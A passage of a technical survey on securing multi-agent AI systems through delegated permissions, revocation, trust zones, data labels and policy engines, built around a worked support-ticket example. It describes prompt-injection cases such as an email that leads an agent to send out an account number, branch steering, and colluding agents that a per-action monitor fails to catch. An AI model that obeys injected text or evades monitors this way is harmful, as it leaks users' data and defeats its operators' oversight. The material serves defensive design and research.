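Below the ceiling, the director still decides how much access to give each associate. In *CLAWARENA-TEAM*, Xiong, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this. They gave 12 models the role of director in 41 synthetic scenarios from fields such as law, medicine and engineering, with 258 rounds of questions in total. The director could read only text and only some of the folders, so it had to delegate. It chose the instructions, underlying model, tools and accessible files for each associate it created. All the directors chose their associates' models from the same pool, so differences in score should come from the directors.

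The benchmark compares what the director granted with what the associate used. Tool precision is the share of granted tool types that the associate used, and file precision is the share of accessible files that it opened. The other two measures are based on whether associates with read-only jobs received tools that can change files, and whether images and audio went to models that can process them. The overall score is the share of rounds completed correctly multiplied by the average of these four measures. For Claude Fable 5, that is 74.4% times 80.6%, or 60.0%.

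| Director | Rounds completed | Tool precision | File precision | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 74.4% | 76.4% | 49.2% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.8% | 69.8% | 45.7% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.6% | 79.9% | 47.5% | 51.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.3% | 67.4% | 44.4% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.2% | 77.3% | 40.8% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.5% | 76.4% | 36.6% | 49.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 64.3% | 76.8% | 41.9% | 49.0% |
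| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.6% | 77.3% | 43.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.9% | 73.9% | 46.3% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 60.9% | 72.5% | 40.7% | 46.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56.6% | 79.0% | 37.9% | 43.9% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 34.5% | 22.4% | 11.7% | 15.3% |

No director reached 50% file precision, so associates typically had access to at least twice as many files as they opened. Every model except GLM-4.7-Flash scored at least 92% on the two measures not shown in the table. The directors mostly chose the right kind of associate but gave it too much access. Using a more expensive model helped little. A run with Fable 5 cost about $93 and one with DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $1.70, but their file precision differed by only 3 points.

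Some of this access may have been reasonable. An associate that searches a folder for one contract needs access to more files than it opens, and the director can't know in advance which ones it will open. The measure also rewards an associate for opening files it doesn't need. However, Xiong and colleagues found in their error analysis that the extra access didn't improve the results.

High file precision doesn't guarantee a well-chosen grant either. In the benchmark, associates tried to open something outside their permissions an average of 0.48 times each under GPT-5.5 and 5.78 times each under DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the two models had almost the same file precision. The counts don't show whether DeepSeek's associates lacked files they needed or were trying to open things they didn't need.

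The results come from a single run with one pool of associates, and stronger or weaker associates might change them. Fable 5's score also partly reflects the work of Claude Opus 4.8, which took over when Fable 5 refused a request.

Agents seem to have a similar habit when they choose tools for themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. It helps when a director narrows permissions, but developers shouldn't rely on it to do so.

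### Cancelling ticket 4127

Suppose the customer withdraws the bug report in minute 20 and the engineer cancels the task. The director has already delegated the code change, and the coder's job is queued for a free sandbox. In minute 25 a sandbox becomes free and the coder starts. The cancellation did not revoke the coder's token, which is valid until minute 45, so unless something else stops the coder, it can edit the branch for 20 minutes.

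Tran-Truong and colleagues designed DelegateGuard's revocation with such queues in mind. It would work as follows:

1. In minute 20, trusted software marks the root grant as revoked, along with every permission derived from it, including the coder's.
2. In minute 25, the coder wakes and asks to edit the branch.
3. The enforcement point looks up the coder's permission and all its ancestors. It finds that they are revoked, refuses the request and logs the reason.

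The check also covers ancestor grants, so the coder's request would fail even if the software had marked only the root grant. Removing the job from the queue is also sensible, but it isn't enough, because the coder might start just as the engineer cancels.

Old permissions can also return through saved copies. If someone saved the coder's state in minute 15 and started a copy from it in minute 30, the copy could bring back a permission that was valid in minute 15 but no longer is. Zhang's runtime compares restored permissions with the current ones and drops any that someone has since revoked.

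Revocation affects only later requests. It doesn't recall a reply that the replier has already sent or stop a program that the coder started in minute 19. To stop the program, someone has to shut down the sandbox.

### Expiry, revocation lists and subtrees

Developers have three main ways to withdraw a permission, and each involves some delay or dependence on other software:

| Method | When the coder loses access after a cancellation in minute 20 | What it depends on |
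|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | when its current token runs out | an issuer that can renew tokens during the task |
| Central revocation list | when the enforcement point next reads the list | a server that supplies the list |
| Invalidation of the whole subtree | at its next request, if the records are up to date | a record of which permission came from which |

Expiry is the simplest way to withdraw a permission, because it works even if nobody notices a problem. With five-minute tokens, the coder would lose access within five minutes of the cancellation, provided the issuer stopped renewing them. But 45 minutes of work would take nine tokens, and an outage at the issuer would interrupt legitimate tasks. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) uses delegations that expire by themselves but can be revoked early if the agent misbehaves. DelegateGuard's prototype has no expiry, although Tran-Truong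 and colleagues say deployments can add it.

A central list lets someone withdraw a token at any moment, but the withdrawal takes effect at each enforcement point only when that point next checks the list. If the code repository downloads the list every ten minutes, the coder may keep its access for up to ten more minutes. Checking with the server at every request nearly removes the delay, but then the developers must decide whether the repository should refuse all requests when the server is down, which halts legitimate work, or allow them all, which makes revocation useless during the outage. *AgentCap* requires a fresh check of every link in the chain for every request.

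Subtree invalidation determines how much a withdrawal covers, so it works alongside a list or a table. With a central table, the software can find and mark all the descendants. If agents create signed tokens on their own, the issuer may have no record of the tester's token, but the enforcement point can still reject it if the tester presents the whole chain and the list includes the coder's token.

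Invalidating a subtree can also stop work that should continue. If one tester serves both ticket 4127 and another ticket, cancelling the first task shouldn't interrupt the second. *Rethinking Access Control* describes a system called VERA that revokes a single link between two agents. A shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent chain of authorization remains valid. Giving the tester a separate token for each task has much the same effect, provided the tester can't use one task's token for the other.

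### Containing one branch of the delegation tree

Sometimes an agent comes under suspicion while its task is still worth finishing. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic circuit breakers that invalidate tokens across the whole chain when a monitor flags suspicious behavior. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, propose something more selective that restricts only the affected branch of the delegation tree and leaves the tokens valid. ("ZTA" stands for zero trust architecture, an approach that checks each request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network.)

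Suppose the coder has delegated to the tester, and a monitor reports that the tester has read a suspicious instruction in one of the program's files. The policy can put the branch that runs from the director through the coder to the tester into normal, restricted or jail mode. In jail mode, its agents might be able to read some diagnostic files but not edit, publish or delegate. The replier keeps its permission because it is on another branch.

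The effect can travel in both directions. A problem with the coder can limit the tester, which depends on it. A problem with the tester can lead to new checks on what the coder does in this branch, without marking the coder as compromised in its other tasks. For each request, the policy engine calculates:

```
allowed now = delegated permissions
              ∩ operations the branch's mode allows
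              ∩ operations the current policy allows
```

The intersection (∩) contains only what the sets have in common, so a change of mode can't give an agent more than the director delegated. If the branch recovers, the policy can restore its operations up to that limit without issuing new tokens.

Khan and Syed haven't tested this on running agents. They work through six cases by hand, using a chain in which a user delegates to agent A, A to B and B to C. C may read and write.

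| Situation | Result for C |
|---|---|
| Every agent is in a normal state | can read and write |
| A is in a degraded state | can read but not write |
| The record of A's state is missing or out of date | can't write |
| C takes in untrusted content | can't write on this branch; other branches are unaffected |
| An agent outside the chain is in a degraded state | no change |
| C's delegated permissions never included writing | can't write, whatever the agents' states |

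These results follow from the example policy, in which A's state matters for writing but not for reading. They illustrate the rule but don't test whether it would contain an attack. Khan and Syed also argue for five security properties. One of these, that an agent cannot exceed its delegated permissions, follows directly from the formula. They acknowledge that existing policy engines might do the same if developers supplied the same information about the chain, and leave that comparison to future work.

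The model also assumes that the delegation records are correct, that nobody has compromised the policy software and that every protected action passes an enforcement point. It refuses requests when information is missing, so an outage in the monitoring system could block legitimate work. Jail mode changes only what the policy engine allows. It doesn't stop actions already in progress, and isolating the running program requires a real sandbox.

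The largest assumption is that something else detects the problem. If the monitor misses the instruction that the tester read, the branch stays in normal mode and the tester keeps all its permissions.

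## What are trust zones, and what may pass between them?

Developers can also limit the harm from an instruction that no monitor notices by grouping agents, data and tools into trust zones in advance. Each zone has one set of identities, rules and logs, and anything that enters or leaves it has to pass a check.

A zone differs from a network segment, which is a group of machines that can reach one another. Machines on the same segment may follow different rules, and one zone may span several data centers. A zone also differs from a sandbox, which isolates a running program. *Build a multi-agent supervisor pattern on Red Hat AI* (2026), from the software company Red Hat, describes three specialized agents that run in one container (a packaged environment for software). Each agent can read what the others leave in memory and use network access that only one of them needs. Credentials also remain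 there after an agent finishes. Sandboxes can enforce the boundaries between zones, but someone must first decide where to put them.

### Zones for ticket 4127

The company could divide the task like this:

| Zone | Associates | Material | Way to send data out of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer text | reader | ticket 4127 | none |
| Private code | coder, tester | branch fix-4127 | none |
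| Outbound messages | replier | a short status from the director | one reply to the customer |

The ticket is untrusted because anyone can file one, whether or not the company has doubts about this customer. The reply can go only to the person who wrote the ticket, who may be an attacker.

The director works with all three zones and holds every permission in the root grant. If the company gives it a delegation-only token, as in Niyikiza's draft, the director never opens the ticket itself, but it still receives the associates' reports.

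### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

An agent can leak data when it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives an example. Alice asks an agent with a tool for fetching web pages to summarize an email. The agent looks up her account number and reads the email, which tells it to send the number to an attacker. It does so through a web request. The leak couldn't have happened if the agent had lacked any one of the account number, the email or the web tool.

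No associate in the table above has all three. The reader sees untrusted text but has no code and no way to send data out. The coder has the code and may encounter untrusted text in the reader's report or a software library, but it can't send anything out. The replier can send a message but sees neither the ticket nor the code.

The associates could still leak the code together. The reader could repeat an injected instruction in its report, and the director could then ask the coder for part of the code and pass it to the replier. Each agent would stay within its own permissions, so the zones need checks on what passes between them. The separation also does little against damage that involves no leak, since a misled coder can still ruin the branch.

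Some tasks need all three in one agent. The software around the agent can then separate them in time. In Dongol's example, the software removes the web tool when the agent reads the email, so the injected request fails. Dongol proves a general version of this result with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. If the software removes every tool that an injected instruction could call, no later than the first untrusted read, and never restores them, an injection can't reveal any secret that the task itself would never reveal.

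The proof covers only single agents, not teams, that follow a plan made before they read untrusted content. This timing matters because Dongol also shows that an agent can leak data if the software waits until just after the read. The proof also assumes that each injected instruction triggers one call, and that the secrets don't affect when the model obeys.

This protection causes problems when the agent needs the tool later, as an agent that answers email does when it has to send something after reading. A person could approve one message, but if the approval covers any use of the sending tool, an injected instruction can make the agent use that approval to send a different message. Approving the exact text prevents this. An attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether a secret matches the approved text, but this leaks far less information. For ticket 4127, the engineer could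 approve the exact reply.

### What happens at a crossing

Suppose the reader has finished and the coder needs to know what to fix. As the report moves from the customer-text zone to the private-code zone, four things should happen:

1. The receiving zone identifies the caller. The reader signs its report, so another agent can't submit one in its name.
2. Software narrows the permission. If the crossing hands over work, the new token must pass the subset test.
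3. The receiving zone applies its own rules. It might refuse any change to the billing files, even with a valid token from elsewhere.
4. Software reduces free text to a fixed format where it can.

For a payment bug, the format could be a short form:

| Field | Allowed content |
|---|---|
| Page with the bug | checkout, invoices or account |
| What went wrong | charged twice, payment refused or other |
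| Error code | three digits |
| Date of the payment | a date |

An instruction to forward customer data doesn't fit in any of these fields. However, the reader can still fill in the form wrongly, and the form may have no field for something the coder needs to know, such as that payments fail only for names with an apostrophe. A free-text field would help, but it would let instructions through again. The company might accept that risk for the coder, which can't send data out, and refuse it for the replier.

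Sometimes an agent discovers partway through a task that it needs another permission. Under version 1.0.0 of A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol from Google for communication between agents, it can pause and ask. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), the request travels up the delegation chain until it reaches someone who can decide. By design, the protocol doesn't define what the new permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it, so the zones' own rules have to.

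### Labels that travel with data

A data label records where material came from and who may see it, which a receiving zone needs to apply its rules. FIDES, a system that Dongol describes, labels content by trust and confidentiality and checks the labels against a policy at each tool call.

When an agent combines several pieces of data, the usual rule is cautious:

```
trust of the result            = lowest trust among the inputs
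confidentiality of the result  = highest confidentiality among the inputs
```

For ticket 4127, that gives:

| Item | Trust | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | untrusted | the company and the customer |
| Code on the branch | trusted | the company |
| Coder's summary, based on both | untrusted | the company |

The mail service would therefore block the coder's summary from going to the customer, even if it contained only the words "we fixed the bug". Software can't reliably determine which inputs influenced which sentence of a model's output, so it has to treat every sentence as influenced by all of them. After a few handoffs, almost everything carries the most restrictive label and the agents can't do much with it.

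Someone then has to define exceptions, which security researchers call declassification. For example, the company could use a simple program to turn the coder's result into "fixed", "not fixed" or "more information needed", and let the customer see that value. Dongol points out that someone has to write such rules for each task.

The labels belong in records that agents can't edit. If a label were just a line in the reader's report, an injected instruction could lead the reader to change it.

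A token is for checking whether the replier may send a message at all, and a label is for checking whether the content behind this message should be able to trigger it. Surapani and colleagues describe the first check in terms of a map of authority and the second in terms of a map of where text came from.

### Red Hat's separate sandboxes

Red Hat built a demonstration in which agents investigate a failure in an online checkout. The director is a Claude model in Anthropic's cloud. Three associates run on the company's own computers and use a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. One checks performance measurements, one searches the logs and one looks up past incidents.

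A small program handles each associate in the same way:

1. It creates a new sandbox that can reach only a public package server.
2. It installs the software the associate needs.
3. It adds network rules that let one named program reach named services, such as the log store and the local model.
4. It runs the associate and collects what it prints.
5. It deletes the sandbox.

The director sends task descriptions and gets summaries back. In the demonstration, the log associate reported an error in a payment program and how many times it occurred. In a real system, the log entries behind that summary could contain customer data and would stay on the company's computers. Task descriptions can leak information too. A request to search for a named customer reveals to Anthropic that the customer exists, so Red Hat recommends describing the service and the time period instead.

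The design doesn't check the log associate's summaries, which go to Anthropic's cloud. Red Hat argues that a misled log associate couldn't reach any external service, but this is true only of direct connections. An injected instruction could make the associate include customer data or a new instruction for the director in its summary. A fixed format would reduce both risks. The published commands add destinations in step 3 without visibly removing the package server. Developers who copy them should check that access to the package server ends before the associate reads anything, because a request to an outside server can carry data.

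Red Hat ran the whole sequence on a real cluster and confirmed that the sandbox blocked a connection until a rule allowed it. The associates worked on simulated data, and Red Hat reports no test with an injected instruction. Creating a sandbox for each associate adds delay, so Red Hat recommends a single sandbox for simple tasks. Red Hat sells the platform. The sandbox software was still a planned feature when Red Hat published the design in July 2026.

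### AgentSandbox

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, draw the boundary between an agent that remembers the user and agents that deal with the outside world. Despite its name, their AgentSandbox framework mainly controls what information each agent receives. A persistent agent keeps the user's profile, including card numbers and contacts, and never talks to outside services itself. To book a trip, the system works as follows:

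1. A data minimizer selects the parts of the profile that the booking requires.
2. A new, short-lived agent receives only those parts and contacts the travel services.
3. A firewall converts incoming content to a fixed format and checks outgoing messages for sensitive data.
4. A response filter cleans the result before the persistent agent reads it.
5. The system discards the short-lived agent, along with any instruction it picked up.

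In one example, a flight search returns an extra note telling the agent to pay $500. The note doesn't match the expected format, so the firewall blocks it.

The firewall's rules are fixed, but the data minimizer and the response filter follow prompts that the system keeps revising based on earlier tasks. Users therefore don't have to write detailed rules, but part of the boundary again depends on a model's judgment.

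Zhang and colleagues tested the framework with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in banking, workplace chat, travel and office work. Averaged over the four areas, the results were:

| Defense | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 58.8% | 44.4% |
| Injection detector | 36.6% | 18.5% | 6.8% |
| Tool filter | 71.2% | 60.1% | 8.9% |
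| AgentSandbox | 82.0% | 65.0% | 4.3% |

The detector stops the agent whenever it suspects an injection, which explains the low completion rates. The tool filter asks the model to choose the tools it needs before it starts and removes the rest. AgentSandbox blocked more attacks than either and cost little in completed work. (The paper's text gives 58.84% as the rate of successful attacks without a defense. That number is actually the rate of completed tasks under attack, and the detailed results for successful attacks average 44.4%.)

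The comparison used one style of attack and a model from August 2024. Attackers who adapt to a defense can succeed much more often. Dongol cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defenses.

### The dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL

AgentSandbox's persistent agent still reads a cleaned version of what came from outside. Under the dual-LLM pattern, which Simon Willison described in 2023, the model that plans never reads untrusted content. A second, quarantined model reads it and answers questions about it. CaMeL, a successor that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, has the planner write the complete plan as a program before either model has seen any outside content. An interpreter then runs the program. For ticket 4127, the plan might be:

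```
ticket = read_ticket(4127)
page   = ask_quarantined_model(ticket, "Which page has the bug?",
                               ["checkout", "invoices", "account"])
result = run_coder("fix-4127", page)
if result == "fixed":
    send_reply("We have fixed the bug.")
else:
    send_reply("We are still working on it.")
```

The interpreter puts the quarantined model's answer into `page`, and the planner never sees it.

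Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call the resulting guarantee control flow integrity. Only the planner determines which operations can run, in what order and under what conditions. If the ticket contains an instruction to forward customer data, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but the interpreter won't forward the data because no line of the plan does so.

The pattern doesn't guarantee that the values in the plan are right. A misleading ticket could make the quarantined model answer "invoices" when the bug is in the checkout, and the coder would then work on the wrong page. If the plan chose between actions based on that answer, an attacker could steer it toward an action that is legitimate in other cases but wrong in this one, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering.

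A manipulated answer can also leak secrets because, as Dongol notes, it can depend on everything the plan gave the quarantined model. If the plan supplied the customer's account number along with the ticket and then emailed the answer to someone, the answer could include the number. The quarantined model should therefore get only the material it needs for the question.

CaMeL also includes policies on how data may move, which can stop some of these leaks. The policies work best when it is clear what a tool does. A rule can restrict who receives an email, but a rule for a click at some position on a screen is much harder to write, because the click's effect depends on what is there.

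Another problem arises when untrusted text contains the steps of the task. Suppose the engineer asks the director to follow the customer's instructions for reproducing the bug. The planner can't write those steps into the plan because it never sees the ticket. If it lets the quarantined model choose the steps, the customer's text controls the sequence of actions, which the pattern should prevent. Foerster and colleagues consider this a fundamental limitation. It also applies to FIDES, in which the planner chooses one action at a time while the system hides the tools' results from it.

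Even without an attack, some tasks are harder when an agent must plan before seeing what it will encounter. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the plan has to allow for cookie banners, failed clicks and programs that may already be open. Their plans averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, although it improved smaller open models' performance by up to 19%.

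### ORBIT's tests with teams of agents

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, tested a version of the dual-LLM pattern in teams of agents with a director at the center. The percentages show how often attacks succeeded:

| Task | Threat | No defense | Dual-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | harmful request from the user | 36% | 9% |
| Writing code | request for malicious software | 11.2% | 8.8% |
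| Fixing several software issues | one compromised agent | 72% | 48% |
| Fixing several software issues | two colluding agents | 30% | 24% |

Hagag and colleagues report only the browsing result as statistically significant. Each task used the model most vulnerable to the attack, so the rows aren't comparable. The pattern also cut 9.2 percentage points from the share of software issues that the agents resolved, with or without an attack. Hagag and colleagues attribute this drop to the quarantined model, whose summaries of tool results left out useful information.

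These figures are weak evidence about CaMeL's central guarantee because none of the reported tests used prompt injection. They used harmful user requests, which reach the trusted planner directly, and compromised agents, which are already part of the team. In ORBIT's version, the quarantined model also summarizes tool results to clean them, whereas CaMeL's planner never sees any results.

A monitor that checked every action did better against one compromised agent, cutting that agent's success rate from 72% to 12%. Each agent's actions could look harmless separately, so the monitor had no effect on the colluding pair, which still succeeded 30% of the time. The attacks followed fixed templates, so Hagag and colleagues warn that the tests probably overstate how well the defenses would work.

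Dividing the work can raise the risk. In the browsing test, harmful requests succeeded 17% of the time when the model Qwen3-235B worked alone and 36% when it worked in a team with a director.

### When zones belong to different organizations

Within one company, the operator can issue every agent's identity, write the rules for every zone and keep all the logs. But suppose the director, with the engineer's approval, has to ask a payment company's support agent about an error code. Neither company controls the other's agents, so the two companies need a shared way to identify agents.

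Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, use a central service called the Provider. It would work like this:

1. A person at the payment company registers the support agent with the Provider and supplies a batch of one-time keys. A contact policy gives the software company's director an allowance of ten keys.
2. The director asks to contact the support agent. The Provider checks the policy, hands over one key and reduces the director's allowance to nine.
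3. The two agents use that key and the director's own key to calculate a shared secret.
4. The support agent creates an access token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. It encrypts the token with the shared secret and sends it to the director.
5. The director attaches the token to each request. The support agent checks the holder, expiry and request count without contacting the Provider.

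When the token runs out, the director has to get another key. The extra time for a series of requests is therefore:

```
extra time = (round trip to the Provider + cryptography)
             × number of tokens needed
```

Allowing more requests per token means fewer delays, but lets a hijacked agent make more requests before it has to return to the Provider. In tests with agents on different continents and ten requests per token, SAGA added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took between 28 and 365 seconds.

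Syros and colleagues also built eight attacking agents. SAGA rejected seven, including one with a token issued to another agent. The eighth had a valid token of its own, so it could communicate until the token expired or reached its request limit.

SAGA's tokens limit who may contact an agent and how often, but contain no fields for actions or resources, so the payment company still needs its own rules about what the support agent may reveal. SAGA also lets only verified people register agents, so the director can't register an associate it has just created, such as the coder. The coder would have to share the director's identity or send its questions through the director.

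Everyone also has to trust the Provider. Syros and colleagues assume that it follows the rules, although it may watch who contacts whom. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) describes the Provider's two roles as keeping the registry and enforcing the contact policies. A dishonest Provider could therefore hide an agent or ignore its owner's policy. SAGA could in principle have several Providers, but when Syros and colleagues published it, nobody had designed the protocols for them to work together.

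*BlockA2A* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a blockchain, a ledger that many parties maintain together, to store records for auditors and run programs that control access. Agents identify themselves with decentralized identifiers, which don't require a central registry. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a competing protocol, argues that most such identifiers depend on blockchain lookups, which can be slow or unavailable, and that an identifier can't establish trust by itself. The payment company could confirm that the same party controls the director's identifier each time, but it would still need other evidence that this party is the software company.

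*InterSAGE*, the same team's successor to BlockA2A, uses ordinary cryptography instead of a blockchain so that it can also run on small devices and on networks with no outside connection.

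## What does a policy engine decide, and where must it sit?

The policy engine needs more than a token to decide on a request, whether the request comes from the company's own coder or from another organization's agent. The token records the permissions someone has given its holder, but the engine must also check the policy, which contains the rules that apply now.

Suppose the company freezes all changes to its billing files in minute 20 because its accountants are closing the month. The coder's token for branch fix-4127 is still valid until minute 45, but the engine refuses edits to billing files on that branch while allowing other edits. Conversely, even if the rules let coders edit branches in general, a coder can't edit this branch without a token for it.

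### One edit, step by step

Suppose the coder asks to change a line in the checkout program. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, and Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, describe similar ways to handle such a request. Combined, they would work like this:

1. **Standard form.** Software puts the request's fields in a fixed order and drops empty ones, so that two requests for the same edit become the same text. In an example from Fatmi, three differently written requests to send one email all produce the same hash.
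2. **Token.** The software checks the token's signature, holder, expiry and limits.
3. **Rules.** The engine compares the request with the current rules and with relevant facts, such as the billing freeze.
4. **Decision.** The engine allows the edit, denies it or asks a person. If no rule applies or the engine fails, the edit doesn't happen.
5. **Log.** The engine records the request's hash, the version of the rules, a hash of the facts it used and the decision. Each record also contains the hash of the previous one, which exposes later changes to the log.
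6. **Execution.** The enforcement point makes the edit only if it receives the engine's signed approval for that exact request.

Because the log identifies the rules and facts used, an auditor who has kept copies of both can repeat the decision and should get the same answer. The auditor couldn't do this with a model's reasoning, which may differ from one run to the next.

Fatmi measured a median decision time of 2.24 milliseconds on one computer and reports that none of 80,000 attempts to bypass the engine succeeded. The reported "coverage" doesn't fit with the bypass result. Fatmi defines coverage in terms of actions that ran without a valid approval and gives it as 99.93% in normal operation, which would mean that 7 in 10,000 attempts ran without one. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberate faults and malformed requests, so the measure may have counted something other than completed actions.

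### Coordinating agents doesn't authorize their actions

Fatmi argues that a separate policy engine serves a purpose even though a director already decides which agent does what. The software a director uses to plan and assign work can check that the steps are in a sensible order and that the coder is the right agent to make an edit. But it finishes these checks before the edit takes effect, and none of them compares the edit with the current rules. If the director tells the coder to change a billing file, that shows only that the director requested the change, not that the rules allow it.

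A developer could make coordination software refuse an action at the moment of execution by adding a check, so Fatmi's claim that this is structurally impossible is too strong. The coordination software would then contain a policy engine, and the developer would have to make sure the agents couldn't tamper with it.

### Keeping the engine out of the agents' reach

If the company stored its rules in a file on branch fix-4127, the coder could change them with its ordinary editing permission. Sharma and Shah therefore place the engine, the token checks, the sandbox controls and the log in a trusted part of the system and keep the language models outside it. The facts the engine uses need the same protection. A rule that allows a merge only after the tests pass does not work if the coder can write the test record.

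The engine also has to sit on every route to a tool. Sharma and Shah warn that agents can bypass an engine that runs as an ordinary service if they have another way to reach a tool or the network. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) describe such a gap in *Progent*. When their system runs as a proxy between an agent and outside tool servers, it can't check tools built into the agent.

Even an engine on the right route can misjudge a request if it checks only the last agent in the chain. If an instruction in the ticket reaches the coder through the reader, the coder's request still arrives with a valid token, which is the confused deputy problem again. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine that traces requests across agents. Developers label each agent, tool and database in advance, and write rules for whether the engine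 blocks, allows or asks about particular paths between them. The paper reports that no attack succeeded in its benchmark tests, which assumed that the tools were trustworthy.

### A policy for ticket 4127

The company might want these rules:

- The coder may edit branch fix-4127.
- Nobody may edit billing files during the freeze.
- The engineer must approve the reply to the customer.
- The engine refuses everything else.

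In a simplified version of Progent's notation, that would be:

```
forbid edit_file  when { path match "billing/.*" }
allow  edit_file  when { branch == "fix-4127" }
forbid send_reply when { true }, fallback request user inspection
```

Progent applies "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that no rule matches. An edit to a billing file on fix-4127 matches the first two rules, so Progent blocks it. An edit to the checkout program on fix-4172 matches neither, so Progent blocks that too. The "fallback" in the third rule sends the blocked reply to a person instead of returning an error.

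Many companies already use Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine that works with common cloud software. In its language, Rego, the coder's permission could look like this:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.subject.role == "coder"
    input.action == "edit"
    input.resource.branch == "fix-4127"
}
```

The first line is easy to forget. Without it, a request that doesn't match gets the answer "undefined" instead of "false", and a carelessly written enforcement point might let it through.

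Cedar is another language for writing detailed permissions in cloud services and applications. Shi and colleagues consider such languages unsuited to agents because agents' needs change during a task. Rego can still express the coder's rule, so the harder problem is deciding who may change the rules during the task.

### AgentCap's language

*AgentCap* has a policy language designed for agents. Its engine checks the rules first and then issues a token for the approved call, which typically lasts only seconds. A rule for the reply could be:

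```
grant send_reply {
  action: write
  resource: "tickets/4127/reply"
  intent: [answer_customer]
  trust: >= 0.8
  requires: [read_status]
  ttl: 30s
  budget: 1
  deny_groups: [outbound]
  bound_params: [recipient]
}

deny_combination code_and_outbound {
  private_code + outbound
}
```

The token would last 30 seconds (`ttl`) and cover one call (`budget`). The engine would issue it only if all seven of these conditions held:

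1. AgentCap hasn't cut off the replier for earlier misbehavior.
2. The policy defines a permission called `send_reply`.
3. The recipient's address comes from a trusted source.
4. The replier states an intent that is on the list.
5. The replier's trust score is at least 0.8.
6. The replier already holds a valid token to read the director's status message.
7. The new token wouldn't combine a way to send data out with access to private code in the same session.

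The fourth condition offers little protection by itself, because the model generates the statement of its intent and an injected instruction can change that statement. The condition does prevent the replier from using a token for a purpose other than the one it was issued for.

The third condition is harder to bypass because AgentCap records where each value came from. The company could trust the address field that its ticket system fills in, but not the text that the customer writes. The engine then blocks a reply to an address that appears only in the customer's text, and allows it if the address also appears in the trusted field.

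A policy can also contain rules about delegation and trust scores. Delegation can reduce a token's lifetime, budget and remaining depth, but it must not change the action or resource. A director with permission to edit the whole repository therefore couldn't narrow that permission to the fix-4127 branch for the coder. The company would have to define a separate permission for the branch.

Finally, developers can list the permissions that each legitimate task needs. An analyzer then checks the policy for mistakes before anyone uses it. In a test policy for customer service, it found that no agent could delete a customer's record, because deletion required a second permission and another rule forbade combining the two. The analyzer can't detect whether a developer trusted the wrong source.

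### AgentCap's experiments

*AgentCap* reports tests with GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on two prompt-injection benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones. InjecAgent supplied 1,054 attacked tasks, and the researchers built 51 ordinary ones from its materials.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without and with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, without and with AgentCap | Loss in ordinary tasks completed |
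|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% | 5.9 points |

The losses in the last column are 3 to 7 tasks each, and each result comes from a single run, so the differences between the losses may be noise. The fall in successful attacks is much too large to be noise.

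The policies had gaps despite the zeros. Some of the attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o used inputs the policy didn't protect, or data fields whose source nobody had labeled. Others only changed the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent.

The researchers wrote the policies by hand from the benchmarks' tool and task descriptions, and didn't change them after the tests began. They therefore knew what kinds of tasks the agents would get, which a company writing rules for future support tickets wouldn't know.

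In smaller tests with agents that delegate, AgentCap blocked all nine attempts to widen a delegated permission or reuse one in an unrelated session. Each type of check took less than 0.2 milliseconds.

### Trust scores or named states?

AgentCap's trust score falls when the engine refuses a request or the surrounding system reports an anomaly, and rises slowly after normal actions:

```
after an anomaly:       new score = score × (1 − 0.3)
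after a normal action:  new score = score + 0.01 × (1 − score)
```

Every agent starts with a score of 0.8. Three anomalies in a row reduce it to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. With the default thresholds, the agent loses its permissions to change things after the second anomaly and all its permissions after the third.

Sharma and Shah object to opaque trust scores and prefer a few named states, such as normal, restricted, quarantined and reviewed, with fixed triggers for moving between them. A trigger might be repeated refusals or a failed integrity check. An operator can then see what state an agent is in and why. Sharma and Shah haven't tested this design.

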